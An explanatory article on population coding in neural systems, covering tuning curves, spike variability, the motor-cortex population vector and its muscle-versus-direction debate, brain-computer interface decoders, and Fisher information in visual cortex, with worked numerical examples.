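# Population coding in neural systems: how many broadly tuned neurons together represent what is seen, done and meant

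## Neurons, tuning curves and activity patterns

In population coding, the joint activity of many neurons represents something, which may be as simple as the angle of an edge or as complex as a face or the meaning of a word. Each neuron responds to a range of things, and no single neuron specifies which of them is present. *Inference and Computation with Population Codes* (Pouget, Dayan and Zemel, 2003) gives examples from several animals. Four neurons in a cricket respond to the direction of a puff of air. Cells in a rat's hippocampus fire according to where the rat is, and cells in a monkey's motor cortex fire according to the direction in which it is about to move its arm.

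The opposite scheme would assign a separate neuron to each thing. The standard example is the "grandmother cell", an imagined neuron that fires only for one's grandmother. Much of the subject concerns where a given brain area falls between these two schemes, and how to find out. Artificial neural networks raise the same questions, since they too represent things in the joint activity of many simple units.

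### Spikes and firing rates

A neuron sends signals down its output fibre as spikes, electrical pulses that last about a millisecond. Spikes from a given neuron look much alike, so they must convey information through their number and timing. Most work on population codes uses the firing rate in spikes per second, which is the number of spikes in a time window, often a few hundred milliseconds, divided by the window's length. This measure ignores when spikes occur within the window, which matters in some systems (the brain locates sounds using timing differences far too short for a spike count to capture), but rates are easy to measure and explain a good deal.

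A neuron usually fires a different number of spikes each time an animal sees the same picture. The standard model of this variability is the Poisson distribution, which describes events that occur at random, independently of each other, at a fixed average rate. For a Poisson neuron, the variance of the spike count equals its mean. A neuron that averages 20 spikes in a one-second window therefore has a standard deviation of about 4.5, so counts of 16 or 24 are common. In a window of a tenth of a second, the same neuron averages 2 spikes with a standard deviation of 1.4, which makes the count a much less reliable signal. The standard deviation relative to the mean is inversely proportional to the square root of the expected count.

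Real neurons follow the model loosely. Butts and Goldman (2006) use it in *Tuning Curves, Neuronal Variability, and Sensory Coding* for cells in the primary visual cortex (V1), the first cortical area to receive signals from the eyes. But Levenstein and Okun (2022) call the Poisson process a crude approximation in *Logarithmically scaled, gamma distributed neuronal spiking*. The chance of a spike depends on the neuron's recent spikes, especially those in the previous 20 milliseconds or so, and slow drifts in a neuron's rate add variability that the model leaves out.

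### Tuning curves

To find out what a neuron responds to, an experimenter picks a property, presents several values of it many times each, and plots the average response against the value. This plot is the neuron's tuning curve. Averaging removes trial-to-trial variability, so the curve gives the expected response, which may differ a lot from the response on any one trial.

Many curves are bell-shaped. A V1 neuron fires most for an edge or bar at one particular angle and less as the bar rotates away from it. In the usual formula the rate is

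*f*(*s*) = *b* + *A* exp(−(*s* − *s*₀)² / 2σ²),

where *s* is the angle of the bar, *s*₀ the angle at the peak, *b* the rate the neuron keeps up regardless, *A* the height of the bell and σ its width. In their model of V1, Pouget and colleagues set σ to 15 degrees and *b* to 5 spikes per second. Half the height of such a bell is still left nearly 18 degrees from the peak.

The cricket's wind-sensitive neurons have cosine curves, which are broader still. Each neuron's firing rate is its maximum, about 40 spikes per second, times the cosine of the angle between the wind and the neuron's best direction, or zero when the cosine is negative. A wind 60 degrees off the best direction produces half the maximum rate. The four best directions are 90 degrees apart, at roughly 45, 135, 225 and 315 degrees.

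Other neurons have tuning curves shaped like ramps, which rise across the range until the neuron can fire no faster, instead of peaking in the middle. In 1926 Edgar Adrian and Yngve Zotterman hung weights from a muscle, recorded from its sensory nerve, and found that heavier weights produced more spikes.

A neuron's preferred stimulus is the value at which its tuning curve peaks, and its selectivity is how strongly its response differs between the conditions tested. A neuron that ranges from 5 to 45 spikes per second across angles is more selective for angle than one that ranges from 20 to 25. Both measures depend on what is tested. If a neuron's response rises steadily with weight, its preferred weight will be the heaviest one in the experiment. A neuron that responds almost equally to all angles may respond very differently to different colours, but an experiment that varies only angle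 will not show this.

### Why one neuron is not enough

A V1 neuron with the bell-shaped curve above responds most strongly to upright bars, with a peak of 45 spikes per second. If it fires at 29 spikes per second, the bar could be tilted 15 degrees to the left or to the right, because the curve is symmetric and the average rate is 29 at both tilts. The bar could also be upright but lower in contrast, since fainter bars produce weaker responses. Recording from this neuron for longer would measure its rate more precisely but would not distinguish between these three possibilities.

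Other neurons with overlapping curves remove the ambiguity, as Kriegeskorte and Wei (2021) point out for the left and right tilts in *Neural tuning and representational geometry*. Suppose neuron B is the one just described, and A and C have the same curve shifted 15 degrees in opposite directions. If contrast scales only the part of the response above the resting 5 spikes, the average rates are as follows.

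| Bar shown | A (prefers 15° left) | B (prefers upright) | C (prefers 15° right) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tilted 15° left | 45 | 29 | 10 |
| Tilted 15° right | 10 | 29 | 45 |
| Upright, fainter | 20 | 29 | 20 |
| Upright, full contrast | 29 | 45 | 29 |

Neuron B fires at the same rate in the first three rows, but each row has a different combination of rates. The tuning curves must overlap for this to work. If they were so narrow that a bar only ever drove one neuron, there would be no other rates to compare with its own, and a change in contrast would again look like a change in angle.

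The cricket resolves a similar ambiguity with even fewer cells. Wind from 75 degrees and wind from 15 degrees both drive the 45-degree neuron at about 35 spikes per second, but the first also drives the 135-degree neuron at 20, while the second drives the 315-degree neuron at that rate. Because a cosine is the projection of one direction onto another, the two active rates are in effect the wind's coordinates on a pair of perpendicular axes. Pouget and colleagues found that the wind's direction can be estimated to within a few degrees even with Poisson noise in all four neurons.

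A and B alone would separate every row of the table if there were no noise, but noise often makes them fail. In a tenth of a second, a neuron firing at 20 spikes per second produces only 2 spikes on average, and one firing at 10 produces 1. Adding neurons helps with this too, though how much depends on whether their noise is shared.

### Activity as a point in space

Each row of the table is a vector of three numbers, which is also a point in a space with one axis per neuron. The response to the left-tilted bar is the point (45, 29, 10). With a thousand neurons the space has a thousand axes, but distances and angles work as they do in three dimensions. This space is called activity space, and each population response is one point in it.

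As a bar rotates smoothly, the point representing the neurons' responses traces a smooth curve. Kriegeskorte and Wei show that for two neurons with wave-shaped tuning whose peaks lie a quarter of a cycle apart, the curve is a circle. Shifting the peaks stretches the circle into an ellipse. With some other tuning curves, the curve crosses itself, and at the crossing two different angles produce the same responses from both neurons, as in the tilted-bar problem. A third neuron can remove this ambiguity if it responds differently to the two angles. On real trials, noise scatters the responses, so each angle corresponds to a cloud of points around its place on the curve.

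The simplest way to decode a population response is a linear readout, which multiplies each neuron's rate by a fixed weight and adds up the results, perhaps with a threshold on the total. Weights of −1 for A, 0 for B and +1 for C are enough to distinguish left tilt from right. The sum is −35 for the left-tilted bar, +35 for the right-tilted one and 0 for an upright bar of any contrast. The readout projects the response onto one axis through activity space, and the threshold is a flat boundary perpendicular to that axis.

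B has a weight of zero even though it is the most active of the three neurons when the bar is upright. Pouget and colleagues derive that, for telling apart two angles just either side of upright, the best weight for a Poisson neuron is the slope of its tuning curve at upright divided by its firing rate there. B's tuning curve peaks at upright, so its slope there is zero. B therefore fires at the same rate for both angles, and its spikes don't help tell them apart.

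Linear readouts are popular partly because a neuron receiving input from A, B and C does something similar, adding up signals that its synapses have made stronger or weaker. But the size of the sum depends on contrast as well as tilt, so only its sign is reliable. If the contrast of the bar tilted 15 degrees to the right is halved, which halves the neurons' responses above rest, the sum falls from 35 to 17, the same as for a full-contrast bar tilted less than 6 degrees. A successful readout also shows only that the information is available. Pouget and colleagues doubt that the brain has much reason to recover the stimulus explicitly, since one population mostly sends signals to another, which has its own population code.

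### Layers of artificial networks

An artificial neural network consists of units arranged in layers. *Neural correlates of sparse coding and dimensionality reduction* (Beyeler, Rounds and colleagues, 2019) describes units that multiply their inputs by weights, add up the results and pass the total through a fixed function, such as one that replaces negative totals with zero. Each unit is therefore a linear readout of the previous layer followed by a nonlinear function. The outputs of a whole layer form a vector, which is a point in an activity space, just as the firing rates of a group of neurons are.

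Artificial neural networks have no spikes. A unit's output is a number, which some networks allow to be negative, and the same input normally gives exactly the same output. The closest biological counterpart to a list of unit outputs is the list of average firing rates that the tuning curves predict, before any noise. Researchers can also record every unit's output for as many inputs as they like, which is far more than any brain recording allows. A tuning curve for an artificial unit still involves averaging, for example over the many images that contain a bar at a given angle or the many sentences that contain a given word.

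### Counting patterns

The number of things a population can represent depends on how many of its cells can be active at once. In a simplified population of ten neurons that are each either on or off, there are 10 possible patterns if each item turns on one cell, 120 if each item turns on three, and 2¹⁰, or 1,024, if any combination is allowed, including all cells off. With a thousand neurons, these counts become 1,000, about 166 million, and a number with more than 300 digits. Graded responses allow more patterns. Beyeler and colleagues give the maximum as *M* to the power *N* for *N* neurons with *M* levels of activity each, so ten neurons with five levels have almost ten million patterns.

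A local code assigns one cell to each item, though it may include several copies of each cell. A dense code uses all combinations of cells. A sparse code lies between the two and activates a small fraction of the cells for each item. A code that activates three cells in a thousand is clearly sparse, but three in ten is borderline.

Dense codes have far more capacity than local codes, but *Sparse coding* (Foldiak and Endres, 2008) argues that capacity isn't all that matters. Most of a dense code's capacity would go unused, since about 40 extra neurons are enough to give every moment of a lifetime its own pattern. Dense codes are also hard to use, because a downstream cell has to take the whole population into account and two patterns present at once blend together. A local code avoids both difficulties because each item has its own cell. Two items activate two cells, and attaching a new response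 to an item only requires strengthening one cell's connections. However, nothing learned about one item carries over to a similar one, because their patterns share no cells.

Sparse codes get some of both, but the ten-cell example shows that they can be ambiguous when two patterns are active together. If two three-cell patterns share no cells, turning both on activates six cells. Those six cells can be split into two groups of three in ten ways, so if all 120 patterns are in use, the pair is ambiguous. A large population that uses only a tiny part of its possible patterns rarely has this problem. Sparse codes also use less energy, because spikes take a lot of it, and a single layer of connections can learn from them more easily. The best-known candidates for such a code are cells in the human temporal lobe that respond to a particular familiar person.

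### From one electrode to thousands of cells

For most of the twentieth century, experimenters recorded by slowly lowering a single metal electrode through the brain until it picked up a cell that fired vigorously. As Levenstein and Okun explain, this selected for fast-firing cells. *Past, present and future of spike sorting techniques* estimates that about a hundred neurons are within reach of an electrode's tip, but a recording usually identified fewer than ten. Some researchers suggested that over 90% of cortical neurons were silent. Later recordings used glass pipettes placed against individual cells, a method that does not require a cell to fire often to be found. They showed that most cells fire at low rates and few are silent. In one study of the part of rodent cortex that receives signals from the whiskers, 14 of 106 cells were silent.

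Meanwhile, the number of neurons that one experiment could record at once doubled about every seven years, according to Stevenson Lab's *Tracking Advances in Neural Recording*. Bundles of wires and early silicon probes had between 4 and 64 recording sites. Neuropixels, a silicon probe now used in thousands of laboratories, records on 384 channels. Chang, Dasgupta and colleagues (2026) used two copies of a 1,536-channel version to record an average of 1,139 neurons at a time in mice (*Neuropixels 1536 Channel Quad Base probe reveals brain-wide communication*). Microscopes can record up to a million neurons in the mouse cortex, but only about twice a second and through calcium signals, which track spikes indirectly.

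Larger samples changed which neurons researchers found. Someone who searches with a favourite stimulus finds cells that respond strongly to it, and may drop the rest as unresponsive. In *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour*, Meshulam, Angelaki and colleagues (2025) placed 699 probes on a grid across the mouse brain, rather than choosing regions based on earlier findings, and isolated 75,708 neurons. They found activity related to the animal's movements almost everywhere. The selection bias was smaller in some earlier work. *A method to estimate the number of neurons supporting visual orientation discrimination* cites recordings from arrays implanted in the upper layers of V1, which found about the same share of orientation-tuned cells as single electrodes had. The new probes have not removed the bias entirely, because an electrode still cannot detect a cell that does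 not fire. Many of the classic results on population codes also come from neurons recorded one at a time, on different days, which the experimenters then pooled as if all of them had been active together.

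## Reading arm direction from motor cortex

The best known of these pooled populations is in the motor cortex, a brain region that sends signals to the spinal cord. Without this region, an animal can hardly make a deliberate arm movement. By the late 1960s experimenters were recording from single cells there while monkeys pushed and pulled a handle. Many cells fired faster for one movement than for the other, and some fired faster the harder the monkey pushed. But two opposite movements give only two points on a tuning curve, too few to show its shape.

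### Eight directions

In *On the Relations Between the Direction of Two-Dimensional Arm Movements*, Georgopoulos, Kalaska and colleagues (1982) trained four rhesus monkeys to slide a lightweight handle across a slightly tilted board. A monkey held the handle over a central lamp for one to three seconds, until one of eight lamps 8 centimetres away lit up, and then moved it to that lamp for a drink. All the movements had the same starting point and length, and differed only in direction, in steps of 45 degrees.

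The experimenters found 606 cells that were active when the monkey moved its shoulder or elbow. Nearly half of them were silent during the task but fired during other arm movements, such as drawing the arm back. Of the remaining 323, 241 had a clear preferred direction, and their firing fell off gradually on either side of it. Another 55 fired differently for different directions but in no orderly way. Only one cell fired for a single direction and no other. The 241 tuned cells are 75% of the 323 active in the task, which is the figure people usually quote, but 40% of all the arm cells.

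The cells' firing already depended on direction before the arm muscles became active, which happened about 80 milliseconds before the hand moved. The tuning therefore did not come from sensory feedback from the moving arm.

### Cosine tuning

For most of the tuned cells a simple formula described the average rate well:

*r*(θ) = *b* + *k* cos(θ − θ₀),

where θ is the direction of the movement, θ₀ the cell's preferred direction, *b* its average rate over all directions and *k* the amount by which the rate rises above *b* at the peak. One cell had a *b* of 32 spikes per second, a *k* of 23 and a preferred direction of 161 degrees, so it fired at about 55 spikes per second for movements that way and at about 10 for movements the opposite way. In three-quarters of the 241 cells the formula accounted for at least 70% of the variation between directions. The other cells had narrower bells.

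Because cos(θ − θ₀) equals cos θ cos θ₀ + sin θ sin θ₀, a cosine-tuned cell's firing rate is a baseline plus a weighted sum of the movement's *x* and *y* components, and ordinary linear regression gives the weights. For movements in three dimensions, the formula only gains a *z* term.

The cricket needs four wind neurons to cover two axes because their firing rates cannot be negative. A motor cortex cell with a high enough baseline rate can represent negative values by firing below it. The motor cortex has many thousands of such cells, but three could in principle represent every direction in space, as Dayan and Abbott point out in *Theoretical Neuroscience*.

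### The population vector

In 1986 Georgopoulos and two colleagues published a three-dimensional version of the experiment. A monkey pushed a central button and then one of eight others at the corners of a cube around it. Of 282 cells, 224 fitted the cosine formula, 41 fired about equally for all directions, and 17 were selective for direction but did not fit the formula.

To decode the direction, the experimenters gave each of the 224 cells an arrow along its preferred direction. The arrow's length was the cell's rate minus its baseline *b*, and if the rate was below the baseline the arrow pointed the opposite way. They then added all the arrows end to end. The result is the population vector,

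**P** = Σ (*r*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ) **c**ᵢ,

where **c**ᵢ is an arrow of length one along the preferred direction of cell *i*.

Take four cells, each with a *b* of 20 and a *k* of 10 spikes per second, and a reach at 30 degrees.

| Preferred direction | Rate | Rate minus baseline | Arrow (*x*, *y*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 28.7 | 8.7 | (8.7, 0) |
| 90° | 25.0 | 5.0 | (0, 5.0) |
| 180° | 11.3 | −8.7 | (8.7, 0) |
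| 270° | 15.0 | −5.0 | (0, 5.0) |

The arrows add up to (17.3, 10.0), which points at exactly 30 degrees. The two cells that fired below their baselines contributed as much as the two that fired above theirs.

With the 224 real cells, the population vector missed the true direction by 15.8 degrees on average, ranging from 7 to 22 degrees across targets. A second monkey supplied only 12 usable cells, and the average error was 30.4 degrees. Random sets of 12 cells from the first monkey gave a similar error of 29.7 degrees, so the second monkey's error was probably larger because it had fewer cells. But if random scatter had caused all of the error, going from 12 cells to 224 should have cut it to about a quarter. It only halved, which suggests that part of the error was systematic.

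The population vector also indicates the direction of a movement before the arm moves. When the experimenters recalculated it every 20 milliseconds, it came to point toward the target during the monkey's reaction time. When the monkey had to wait up to three seconds with the target in view, the vector pointed toward the target during the wait.

### Correcting for uneven preferred directions

One source of systematic error is an uneven spread of preferred directions. Suppose the reach is still at 30 degrees, but the three cells have preferred directions of 0, 45 and 90 degrees. Their rates are 28.7, 29.7 and 25.0, and their arrows are (8.7, 0), (6.8, 6.8) and (0, 5.0). The sum is (15.5, 11.8), which points at about 37 degrees. The rates have no noise and every cell follows the formula exactly, but the preferred directions bunch around 45 degrees and pull the sum toward it. With the same cells,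 a reach at 0 degrees would be read as about 18 degrees.

The population vector is correct on average only if preferred directions are spread evenly and the cells on one side aren't systematically more deeply tuned than those on the other. In the 1982 study, 50 of the 241 cells had preferred directions near 45 degrees, away from the monkey's body, and only 15 had preferred directions near 225 degrees, toward it. Georgopoulos and colleagues suspected that this imbalance had to do with the task, since the cells for pulling the arm back were the ones that had stayed silent.

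The remedy is to work out how the bunching distorts the sum and undo it. For the three cells, write *x* and *y* for the cosine and sine of the true direction, and *X* and *Y* for the two components of the population vector. Adding up the arrows gives

*X* = 10 (1.5*x* + 0.5*y*)
*Y* = 10 (0.5*x* + 1.5*y*).

The numbers on the right depend only on the cells' tuning, which the experimenter already knows. Solving for *x* and *y* gives *x* = (0.75*X* − 0.25*Y*)/10 = 0.87 and *y* = (0.75*Y* − 0.25*X*)/10 = 0.50, which is again a direction of 30 degrees.

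This is still a linear readout, and all that has changed is the arrow for each cell. The corrected arrows for the cells with preferred directions of 0 and 90 degrees point at −18 and 108 degrees, further apart than the preferred directions themselves, and the arrow for the middle cell is half as long as before. For any number of cells the same correction is the standard least-squares formula,

**v** = (*B*ᵀ*B*)⁻¹ *B*ᵀ **r**,

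where **r** lists the rates above baseline and each row of *B* holds one cell's preferred direction scaled by its *k*. As *The influence of non-stationarity of spike signals on decoding performance* (2023) points out, the correction changes nothing if the preferred directions are evenly spread. The four cells in the table are such a case.

In 1994 Emilio Salinas and Laurence Abbott introduced a fuller version, the optimal linear estimator, which chooses the arrows that give the most accurate linear estimate on average. It was more accurate than the population vector and needed far fewer neurons. They also found that a linear method does about as well as more elaborate statistical methods when tuning curves are close to cosines. The elaborate methods include likelihood methods, which find the direction that makes the observed spike counts most probable, and they help most when the curves have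 other shapes.

The correction can't supply information that the cells lack. If the three preferred directions were 40, 45 and 50 degrees, the formula would still give 30 degrees without noise, but only by greatly magnifying tiny differences between three almost identical rates. With equal noise in each cell, the variance of the estimate would be about 200 times larger perpendicular to the 45-degree line than along it.

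### Hand direction or muscles

These findings do not establish that the cells represent the direction of the hand's movement. Georgopoulos and colleagues acknowledged this in 1982, noting that the directions of motion and force were partly correlated in their task. A long dispute followed because the anatomy suggests an obvious alternative. Some motor cortex cells connect directly to the neurons that drive the muscles, so perhaps the motor cortex simply controls muscles.

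In 1988 Ferdinando Mussa-Ivaldi pointed out that motor cortex cells would show cosine tuning to hand direction whether they encoded that direction or changes in muscle length. When the hand moves a short distance from a fixed posture, each arm muscle shortens or lengthens at a rate proportional to the cosine of the angle between the hand's direction and the direction that shortens that muscle fastest. A cell whose firing rate follows the shortening of one muscle is therefore cosine-tuned to hand direction. So is a cell that follows several muscles, because a sum of such cosines is also a cosine. For example, cos θ + cos(θ − 90°) equals about 1.41 cos(θ − 45°).

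In 2000, Emanuel Todorov modeled the whole path from cortex to hand. In his model, a cortical cell only adds to the activation of a group of muscles. At the same level of activation, a muscle pulls less hard when it is shortening than when it is held still, and less hard when it is short than when it is long. The cortical signal has to make up for both effects to move the hand as intended. As a result, the population vector in the model is a sum of four terms, for the force on outside objects, the acceleration of the arm, the velocity of the hand and its displacement.

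Todorov gave the arm a mass of 1 kilogram and a damping of 10 newtons for each metre per second. In a smooth 10-centimetre reach lasting half a second, the hand's speed peaks at roughly 0.4 metres per second. The force needed to overcome damping therefore peaks at nearly 4 newtons, while the force needed to accelerate the arm peaks at a little over 2. As a result, the population vector follows the hand's velocity quite closely, although every cell in the model only drives muscles. If the hand pushes against something that doesn't move, there is no damping to overcome and the activity of the same cells follows force, as in the earliest experiments.

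The model also accounted for some results that had looked like evidence of a more abstract code. When monkeys drew spirals, the population vector led the hand by about 100 milliseconds on tight curves but only about 30 on wide ones, so the cortex seemed to be less involved in drawing the wide ones. Todorov's model produced a similar pattern with a fixed delay of 100 milliseconds, because its acceleration and displacement terms tilt the vector away from the hand's direction by an amount that depends on the curve.

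He also generated 290 artificial cells with no separate term for direction and classified them with a published method. The method labelled 43% of them as direction cells, compared with the 47% of real motor cortex cells it had labelled that way.

Moran and Schwartz, whose work was at issue, replied the same year. In *Motor cortical representation of speed and direction during reaching* (1999), they had recorded both cells and muscles and found that the preferred directions of the muscles were distributed differently from those of the cells. They now objected that Todorov's model muscles acted as springs even when inactive, so that a relaxed arm would float at chest height instead of dropping, and that without the springs the lag would shrink on tight curves instead of growing. Todorov answered that real muscles do have stiffness, and repeated the calculation with a much more detailed muscle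 model that had 19 measured parameters. The pattern of lags was much the same.

Georgopoulos and James Ashe reran their classification without a step that Todorov had blamed for part of the bias, and the share of direction cells fell only from 47% to 43%. Todorov replied that without that step the method still labelled 26% of his artificial cells as direction cells, though none of them were. I think he has the stronger argument, because the method can only be tested on artificial cells, where the right answer is known. But its false positives don't show that the real cortex has no direction cells.

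In *Muscle and Movement Representations in the Primary Motor Cortex*, Kakei, Hoffman and Strick had a monkey move its wrist with the forearm turned to different positions, so that the same movement in space required different muscles. Of 88 cells, 28 changed their activity with forearm position much as muscles do. The activity of another 44 varied with the direction of the movement in space, regardless of forearm position.

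This is less direct evidence for an abstract code in half the cells than it looks. Most of the 44 kept their preferred directions but changed how strongly they fired when the forearm turned, and that change can be enough to control muscles. For example, if a muscle adds up equally strong input from two cells with preferred directions of 0 and 90 degrees, it is most active at 45 degrees. If turning the forearm doubles the response of the first cell, the muscle's best direction moves to about 27 degrees, though neither cell's preferred direction has changed.

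Researchers still disagree about whether motor cortex activity represents the direction of the hand or commands to muscles. *From the motor cortex to the movement and back again* (2017) again derives direction tuning from the geometry of the arm and the dynamics of its muscles. In *Coding of movement in the motor cortex*, Georgopoulos and Carpenter (2015) defend the population code and complain that the field has forgotten how big an advance it was to relate the motor cortex to the hand's movement in space. They also point to the code's use in controlling a prosthesis. That is a good argument that the code is useful, but a decoder can work on any signal that correlates with hand direction, including a command to muscles. Deciding between the two interpretations requires altering the activity and observing what the arm does.

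### Preparation and dynamics

Neither reading easily explains why cells in the motor cortex can be active for seconds before a reach while the arm stays still. If the cells drive muscles, the arm should move, so Todorov had to assume that something in the spinal cord blocks the signal.

Matthew Kaufman and colleagues later proposed an explanation that needs no block. Suppose a muscle's input is the sum of the rates of two cells. If one cell speeds up by 10 spikes per second and the other slows down by 10, the sum is unchanged and the muscle does nothing. Because there are many more cells than muscles, many patterns of activity cancel out in this way, and preparation could take place entirely within them. Together, these patterns are called the null space.

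*Cortical activity in the null space* (2017) contrasts this with Georgopoulos's finding that the population vector already points toward the target during the wait, which means that the activity does not cancel in that readout. The commentary suggests that a difference in method explains the discrepancy. Kaufman's monkeys had to keep their eyes on the centre during the wait and Georgopoulos's did not, and gaze affects firing in these areas. The conflict may also be smaller than it seems, because a population vector weights cells by their preferred directions, not by their connections to muscles. A pattern could cancel at the muscles and still produce a population vector.

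The null space is part of a broader approach that treats the motor cortex as a dynamical system, in which the population's activity at one moment largely determines its activity at the next. Preparation brings the population to a starting point in activity space, and the movement unfolds from there. On this view, a given cell may not represent any movement variable. The model explains some puzzling behavior of single cells, such as firing that rises and falls several times during one simple reach, as part of an oscillation shared by the whole population.

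Cosine tuning is compatible with this too. If the starting points for the different reach directions lie on a circle and the activity evolves linearly, then every cell's rate at every later moment is a baseline plus a cosine of the reach direction. The cell's preferred direction can still change during the movement.

### Brain-computer interfaces

A brain-computer interface turns recorded brain activity into commands for a device such as a cursor or a robot arm, and it only needs a decoder that works. Taylor, Tillery and Schwartz (2002), in *Direct cortical control of 3D neuroprosthetic devices*, used the population vector with only about 18 cells to move a cursor to targets in a three-dimensional virtual space. In the reaching experiment, decoding from 12 cells gave 30-degree errors, but here the animal could see the cursor and correct the decoder's mistakes on the way to the target.

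Speed causes a further problem. *Decoding arm speed during reaching* (2018) compares two ways it might affect a cell. Moving faster could deepen the cell's direction tuning, or it could also add spikes regardless of direction. A decoder that subtracts a fixed baseline would treat these added spikes as evidence about direction. The errors cancel if the cells' preferred directions are evenly spread. With the three cells at 0, 45 and 90 degrees, 5 extra spikes per second in each would turn the corrected estimate of 30 degrees into about 36 and make the movement look 60% faster than it was. The tests covered 36 simulated units, with even and uneven preferred directions, and then live control of a cursor. Besides a standard optimal linear estimator, they included a neural network and a regression straight from firing rates to velocity, to see whether these could compensate for the added spikes.

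The 1982 experiment is still the textbook introduction to vector decoding, and *Vectorial principles of sensorimotor decoding* (2025) reviews it in detail. Decoders have since moved beyond the plain population vector. *The influence of non-stationarity of spike signals on decoding performance* tests three decoders on simulated recordings. The optimal linear estimator has 288 parameters there, three for each of 96 neurons. The Kalman filter predicts the next velocity from the last one, then corrects that prediction using the new firing rates, giving more weight to whichever is more reliable. The recurrent neural network carries an internal state from one moment to the next and can learn nonlinear relations.

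The simulations concern a practical difficulty that all three share. The recorded signals change over time because electrodes shift and cells drop out or change their firing. In the four-cell example, suppose the baseline of the cell that prefers 0 degrees rises overnight from 20 to 25 spikes per second. A decoder that still subtracts 20 will read the 30-degree reach as 24 degrees until someone recalibrates it.

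## Precision and noise in visual cortex

The population vector missed the direction of a reach by 15.8 degrees on average, but another decoder might have done better with the same spikes. Calculating the best accuracy any decoder could achieve requires a model of the noise as well as the tuning curves. Visual cortex is a good place to test such a model because the experimenter can control the stimulus exactly and repeat it hundreds of times. Most of this work concerns the orientation of bars and gratings (patterns of parallel stripes) in V1, and the direction of motion in the middle temporal area (MT), a part of the monkey's visual cortex where most cells fire faster for one direction of motion than for others.

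### Maximum-likelihood decoding

Given the tuning curves of a set of V1 cells and their spike counts on one trial, the Poisson model gives the probability of those counts for each possible angle. The maximum-likelihood decoder picks the angle that makes this probability highest.

A cell with tuning curve *f*(*s*), recorded for *T* seconds, produces *T f*(*s*) spikes on average. The probability that it produces *n* spikes is

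*P*(*n* | *s*) = (*T f*(*s*))ⁿ exp(−*T f*(*s*)) / *n*!

If the cells' noise is independent, the probability of the whole set of counts is the product of the cells' separate probabilities. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum and leaves the best angle where it was:

log *P* = Σ *n*ᵢ log *f*ᵢ(*s*) − *T* Σ *f*ᵢ(*s*) + constant.

The constant contains everything that doesn't depend on *s*. The middle term is the total number of spikes expected from the population. If the cells' preferred angles cover the range evenly, this total is nearly the same for every angle, so the decoder can compare angles using only the first term. For each candidate angle, it multiplies each cell's spike count by the logarithm of that cell's rate at that angle and adds up the results, which is a linear readout of the counts. It then picks the angle with the largest sum.

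For bell-shaped curves with no resting rate, log *f*ᵢ is a parabola centred on the cell's preferred angle *s*ᵢ, and the best angle has a simple form:

*ŝ* = Σ *n*ᵢ*s*ᵢ / Σ *n*ᵢ.

The estimate is the average of the cells' preferred angles, weighted by their spike counts. If cells that prefer 40, 50 and 60 degrees fire 3, 5 and 2 spikes and no other cell fires, the estimate is 49 degrees.

The likelihood method differs from this plain average when cells have a resting rate. A cell with a resting rate of 5 spikes per second will fire some spikes even when the bar is 80 degrees from its preferred angle, and each of them pulls the plain average a long way toward that angle. The logarithm of the tuning curve flattens out far from the peak, so these spikes have almost no effect on how the likelihood method chooses between two nearby angles.

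### Fisher information

On a given trial, the log-likelihood forms a hill when plotted against the candidate angle. The sharper the hill, the narrower the range of angles consistent with the spike counts. Fisher information measures this sharpness as the curvature at the true angle, averaged over trials.

Differentiating the log-likelihood twice gives, for each cell, *n*ᵢ(*f*ᵢ″/*f*ᵢ − *f*ᵢ′²/*f*ᵢ²) − *T f*ᵢ″, where *f*ᵢ′ is the slope of the tuning curve and *f*ᵢ″ the rate at which the slope changes. On average *n*ᵢ equals *T f*ᵢ, so the terms with *f*ᵢ″ cancel and −*T f*ᵢ′²/*f*ᵢ remains. With the sign reversed and the cells added up, this is

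*I* = *T* Σ *f*ᵢ′(*s*)² / *f*ᵢ(*s*).

A decoder that is correct on average cannot have a variance below 1/*I*, which is called the Cramér–Rao bound. The maximum-likelihood decoder comes close to this bound when there are many spikes. The slope in the formula represents the signal, because it determines how much the rate changes with a small change in angle. The rate in the denominator represents the noise, because a Poisson neuron's variance equals its mean.

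For a bell-shaped curve with peak *A* and width σ, the slope at a distance *x* from the preferred angle is −*x f*/σ². The cell's contribution per second is therefore

*A* (*x*²/σ⁴) exp(−*x*²/2σ²).

The contribution is zero at *x* = 0, which is why neuron B could not help distinguish two nearly upright bars. It is greatest at *x* = √2 σ, or about 1.41σ, where the rate is 37% of its peak. The curve is steepest at σ, but between σ and 1.41σ the noise variance falls faster than the squared slope. If σ is 20 degrees, the most informative cells for a bar at a given angle are those whose preferred angles are about 28 degrees to either side.

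Take 180 such cells with preferred angles 1 degree apart, each with a peak of 20 spikes per second, and count spikes for half a second. Because the cells are closely spaced, an integral can replace the sum:

*I* ≈ *T A* √(2π) / (σΔ) = 0.5 × 20 × 2.51 / (20 × 1) = 1.25 per square degree,

where Δ is the spacing. The smallest possible standard deviation is 1/√1.25, or about 0.9 degrees. The spike-weighted average gives the same answer. The population fires about 500 spikes in half a second, and the preferred angles of the cells that fired them scatter around the true angle with a standard deviation of 20 degrees. The average of 500 such values has a standard deviation of 20/√500, which is again 0.9.

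Fisher information also sets the discrimination threshold, the smallest difference an observer can reliably detect. If a decoder has to report whether a bar is tilted left or right of a reference angle, and its estimates scatter with standard deviation 1/√*I*, it will be right 75% of the time when the bar is 0.67/√*I* from the reference. For the 180 cells, this distance is 0.6 degrees.

A cell is most informative about stimuli on the slope of its tuning curve when the stimuli differ only slightly and the population fires enough spikes. Butts and Goldman showed that as a cell's responses become noisier, the stimulus it encodes best moves from the slope to the peak. The most useful cells for telling apart two very different stimuli, such as upward and downward motion, are those that respond most strongly to one of them.

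### When narrower tuning helps

In the formula for the 180 cells, the information *I* is inversely proportional to the tuning width σ. Halving the width to 10 degrees halves the number of spikes, but each spike is four times as informative, so the information doubles and the error falls from 0.9 to 0.6 degrees. For a long time this seemed a general reason for the brain to sharpen its tuning curves.

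Narrower tuning increases the information in the population's spikes only when the stimulus has one unknown property. If cells respond to two properties, such as a spot's horizontal and vertical position, halving the tuning width σ for both cuts the number of spikes to a quarter but makes each spike four times as informative about either property, so the total information stays the same. With three properties, narrower tuning reduces the information. Kechen Zhang and Terrence Sejnowski worked out this rule in 1999.

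Tuning can also be too narrow for the spacing between preferred angles. If the 180 cells had a tuning width of 0.2 degrees, a bar halfway between two preferred angles would drive each of the two nearest cells at less than 1 spike per second, and no cell would fire within half a second on about 40% of trials. With very short time windows, the same problem occurs at larger widths.

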